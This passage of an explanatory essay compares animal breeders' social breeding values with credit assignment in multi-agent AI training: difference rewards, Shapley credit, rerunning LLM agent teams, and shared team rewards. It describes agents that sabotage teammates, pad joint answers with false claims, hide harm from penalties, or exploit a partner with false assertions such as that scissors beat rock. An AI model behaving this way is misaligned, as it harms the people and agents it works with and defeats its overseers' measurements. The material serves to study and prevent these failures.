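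The remedy is to reward each player with the sum of both players' points. If a player defects against a cooperating copy, the copy gets nothing and the reward is 4 points, compared with 6 if both cooperate, so training discourages defection. Sharing weights protects the victim only if its loss counts in the comparison or the reward.

Playing a network against copies of itself can't help when the game is win or lose. Its average result is always one half, as with the fighting cows, and the sum of the two rewards never changes, so the developer can't use either to compare networks. The developer has to use each player's own result or matches against other networks instead, and both reward hindering the opponent.

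Grouping copies also means testing fewer different networks with the same number of agents, as the robot researchers found.

### Charging candidates for their effect on others

The closest equivalent of the total breeding value in machine learning is the difference reward. *Analysing Congestion Problems in Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning* (2017) defines it as

difference reward of agent i = G(everyone) − G(everyone except i),

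where G is the score of the whole system. Nothing agent i does can change the second term, so it can raise its difference reward only by raising the team's score. The subtraction also removes much of the noise that comes from how well the others happened to do.

Suppose agents A, B and C would score 10, 10 and 9 points if they didn't affect one another. A attacks the other two, which lowers each of their scores by 7 points. C helps the other two, which raises each of their scores by 2.

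| Agent | Own score | Team total | Team total without it | Difference reward | Score of each agent if all three were like it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12 | 19 | 21 | −2 | −4 |
| B | 5 | 19 | 14 | 5 | 10 |
| C | 2 | 19 | 13 | 6 | 13 |

Individual selection keeps A, although the other two would do better without it. Selecting on difference rewards reverses the ranking and keeps C, which has the lowest individual score.

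The last column is the total breeding value before subtracting the population's average. It ranks the agents in the same order as the difference reward, but the numbers differ because a difference reward includes what the others do to the agent. B would score 10 among agents like itself, but it gets credit for only 5 here because A takes 7 from it and C gives it 2. Testing each candidate in several random teams reduces this problem. *Balancing Selection Pressures, Multiple Objectives, and Neural Modularity* (2017) points out that a bad agent is unlikely to land in a good team every time.

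Difference rewards remove the incentive to harm others, whether for rank or for resources, unless the agent gains more than the others lose. Suppose A gives up 1 point to destroy 10 of B's. The team's score, G, falls by 11, and so does A's difference reward. B's falls by 10 or 11, depending on whether A would still waste the point if B weren't there. A therefore never gains on B this way, even if they are the only two competing for a place. Difference rewards protect only agents whose scores count in G, so rival teams and customers can still be harmed.

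The reward can be hard to calculate. *Difference Rewards Policy Gradients* (2020) notes that the calculation requires either the complete reward function or a simulator that the developer can reset, and that it isn't obvious what should replace the missing agent. If the replacement were idle but still took up a place at the food, the reward would leave out some of the harm the agent does. The developer could instead compare what the agent did with its own average behaviour. This works for learning, which compares an agent's actions with one another, but it is a poor way to choose between agents, because an agent that attacks every time would look no worse than its own average.

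The timing of the removal also matters. If a developer removes an agent only near the end of a run, after the agent has locked its teammates out of their files, the team may look helpless without it.

### What breeders found hard to estimate

Breeders can't rerun a hen's life without one of her cage mates, so they estimate social effects statistically. Ellen and colleagues say this requires roughly 250 to 500 groups, ideally with two families in each. If all the members of each group are equally related, breeders can't separate a candidate's effect on itself from its effect on others.

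The total is much easier to estimate. In *Using pooled data to estimate variance components and breeding values*, Peeters, Ellen and Bijma (2013) added up survival records for 12,944 hens by cage. The total breeding values they estimated from these cage totals correlated almost perfectly with those from the individual records. In their simulations, the error in the estimated total variance halved when each cage held one family instead of four. A developer who has only team scores could therefore still find out which lineages are good for a team, but not whether a bad lineage performed poorly itself or harmed its teammates.

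Some of the other problems have close parallels in AI training:

- Pig farmers regroup their animals by size, which isn't random and can bias the estimates. A program that matches agents of similar skill, as in Capture the Flag, could do the same.
- In large herds, breeders don't know which animals affect which. Software developers may be better off here if they log which agent changed which file.
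- Social effects may not carry over. Between two crosses of laying hens, the direct genetic effects on survival had a correlation of almost 1, but the social effects had a correlation of only 0.41.

The hen figures make me doubt that one measurement of how an agent treats its group mates would hold for a different population.

### Credit in teams of language models

The clearest recent case of better individuals making a worse group is in *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026). He, Cai and colleagues trained a small Qwen model to find contradictions planted in software documentation. Four copies worked together, and the group's answer was every contradiction that any copy claimed to have found. The F1 score combines the share of contradictions found with the share of claims that were right.

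| Training reward | Group's F1 | Claims that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 10.5% | 33.3% |
| Each agent's own success | 7.7% | 12.2% |
| The team's score | 10.9% | 15.3% |
| Shapley credit | 15.9% | 58.4% |

The agent trained on its own success more than doubled its F1 when working alone. Groups of these agents did worse than untrained groups because they filled the joint answer with false claims. When an agent's F1 is 10%, even a claim with a 6% chance of being right raises its expected score. Selecting on individual scores would have picked the agents that made the group worse, although this wasn't sabotage, since no agent gained from another's failure.

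Shapley credit averages an agent's contribution over every order in which the team could have assembled. It handles duplicate findings better than a difference reward does. If two agents report the same true finding, Shapley credit gives each half the credit, while a difference reward gives neither agent any because the finding stays in the answer when either one is removed.

He and colleagues could calculate this by rescoring the submitted claims, without rerunning the agents. This method would miss some harm, though. If one agent misleads another into making a false claim, the penalty falls on the agent that made the claim. Their system passes half of an agent's positive credit back to the teammates it cited, but it doesn't pass back penalties.

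A designer can catch misleading messages by rerunning the team. In *The Trace Is the State*, Chen, Sun and colleagues (2026) go back to the point where an agent wrote a message, substitute another message from the same agent, and let the rest of the team finish. With four reruns for each alternative, the resulting rankings correlated at 0.69 with a more thorough reference. A neural network that predicted the values without any reruns reached 0.29.

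The method is exact, apart from sampling noise, only if the record contains everything that affects what happens next. It would not catch an agent that secretly changed an outside system. Chen and colleagues also show that deleting an agent can distort comparisons between agents, because its teammates then receive inputs they would never normally see. Swapping messages can miss harm too, because if every message an agent might write is harmful, they all look about equally good.

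*Counterfactual Credit Policy Optimization for Multi-agent Collaboration* assigns credit by removing an agent, but only the one that thinks the problem through first, because removing the one that writes the final answer would leave nothing to score. Compared with a shared reward, crediting the first agent this way raised one model's accuracy from 75.4% to 77.6% on one mathematics test and lowered it from 57.5% to 45% on another.

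The main objection to all of these methods is the amount of computation they need. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) argues that rerunning altered teams becomes computationally demanding and unstable in large workflows. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Test-Time Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning* (2026) favours difference rewards as a compromise, since they need only one altered run per agent. Giving every agent equal credit takes even less computation, but a decisive message then earns no more credit than routine chatter, as *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) points out.

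### Rewarding agents for helping

A developer can avoid working out each agent's credit by adding a fraction w of the other agents' rewards to each agent's own. Harming the others then increases an agent's reward only if it gains more points than w times their total loss. If w is 0.2, an agent has no reason to take 1 point when the others would lose more than 5 in total.

Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, tested how language models respond to their share of a team's reward. An agent could either earn 0.35 points for its own work or pay a fee to discover a danger facing another agent. Discovering the danger earned the team 1 point. With a fee of 0.10, an agent gave up 0.45 points by helping, so it came out ahead only if its share of the team's point was above 45%. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 4.8 and Nemotron-3 Ultra all switched to helping when their share was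 close to the predicted level. Fable 5 helped in 97.9% of the cases where helping reduced its own reward, so not every model needs the extra reward to help.

But rewarding the team's result doesn't guarantee that agents will help. Malenfant also had a program rewrite the prompt of another model, Muse Spark 1.1, to raise the game's score. Team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the rate at which agents paid to look for dangers fell from 51.1% to 0.3%. The agents had learned that the most attractive option was always the dangerous one. Success fell to 12.5% when Malenfant broke that pattern and to zero when he reversed it.

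A more serious worry is that helpful agents are easy to exploit. Piche and colleagues paired differently trained agents in Trust-and-Split. "Greedy" agents learned from their own reward, and "generous" ones from the sum of both agents' rewards. "Reciprocal" agents learned by Advantage Alignment, which favours actions that help the partner when the agent has recently done better than expected, and actions that hurt the partner when the agent has done worse.

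| Pairing | First agent's points per round | Second agent's points per round |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy and greedy | 27.5 | 27.5 |
| Generous and generous | 49.9 | 49.9 |
| Generous and greedy | 17.5 | 50.6 |
| Reciprocal and reciprocal | 41.6 | 41.6 |
| Reciprocal and greedy | 26.2 | 30.0 |
| Reciprocal and generous | 44.9 | 37.1 |

A greedy agent gets only 0.7 points more from a generous partner than another generous agent would, but the partner scores 32.4 points less. Reciprocal agents lose far less to greedy ones. New agents trained against reciprocal agents learned to cooperate, but they also took advantage of generous partners, and two of the eight training runs ended in greedy play.

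This resembles the worry that a less spiteful AI would get worse deals. Macé and colleagues doubt that other agents can tell how spiteful an AI is, and add that competitors may have already committed to a bargaining position. They also think work on spite matters most if alignment fails, in which case the AI that gets the worse deals is misaligned.

Their point about what other agents know is weaker when opponents can practise. Piche and colleagues trained an agent against a fixed copy of GPT-OSS-120B, and it learned to exploit that model, partly by insisting that scissors beat rock. The agent didn't need to know anything about the model's preferences. But an agent can turn down a bad deal without being spiteful, if refusing brings better offers later. Piche and colleagues' experiments don't address the harder question of whether training an agent to retaliate would also teach it to enjoy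 retaliating.

### Changing the tasks and penalising harm

Macé and colleagues also suggest replacing win-or-lose games with tasks that build the same skills. For example, a developer could time two coding agents separately instead of racing them. This removes the reward for hindering an opponent, but it also removes the useful challenge of opponents that get harder to beat as the agents improve. Macé and colleagues make an exception for safety methods that rely on opposition, such as having two AIs debate in front of a judge. They would also remove games like chicken, in which an agent wins by convincing the other that it will accept a crash.

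Developers can also penalise harm directly and search for situations that provoke it. Ellen and colleagues cite an experiment in which breeders counted bouts of feather pecking and selected against them. Pecking fell significantly within three generations. Counting is easier with software, which can log every action, but penalising visible harm also favours agents that hide it.

Removing only the worst offenders may not be enough. One of the two pig companies in Brajon and colleagues' study routinely removed sows that seriously distressed their pen mates, yet its sows fought and bullied more than the other company's. With only one line from each company, we can't tell whether the practice failed or the line would have been even more aggressive without it. The more aggressive sows also lost fewer piglets, so selecting against aggression might increase piglet losses.

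The penalty also has to exempt justified punishment, because agents that never retaliate are easy to exploit. Macé and colleagues say researchers still need good tests for telling retaliation from spite.

### An order of checks

Someone designing a training run could work through these steps:

1. Score some candidates with their rivals present and again with the rivals absent. If an absolute score changes, they can affect one another.
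2. If they don't need to interact, separate their files, hardware and judging. If the finished agents will work together, test them together anyway before choosing which to keep.
3. If they do need to interact, find out what harm wins. Replace ranks with a fixed standard if it wins only rank. If it wins resources, change the reward or the grouping.
4. Remove the top scorers from several different teams, one at a time, and see whether the others do better without them.
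5. Before release, pair the chosen agent with greedy strangers and with generous ones, to see whether it gets exploited or does the exploiting.
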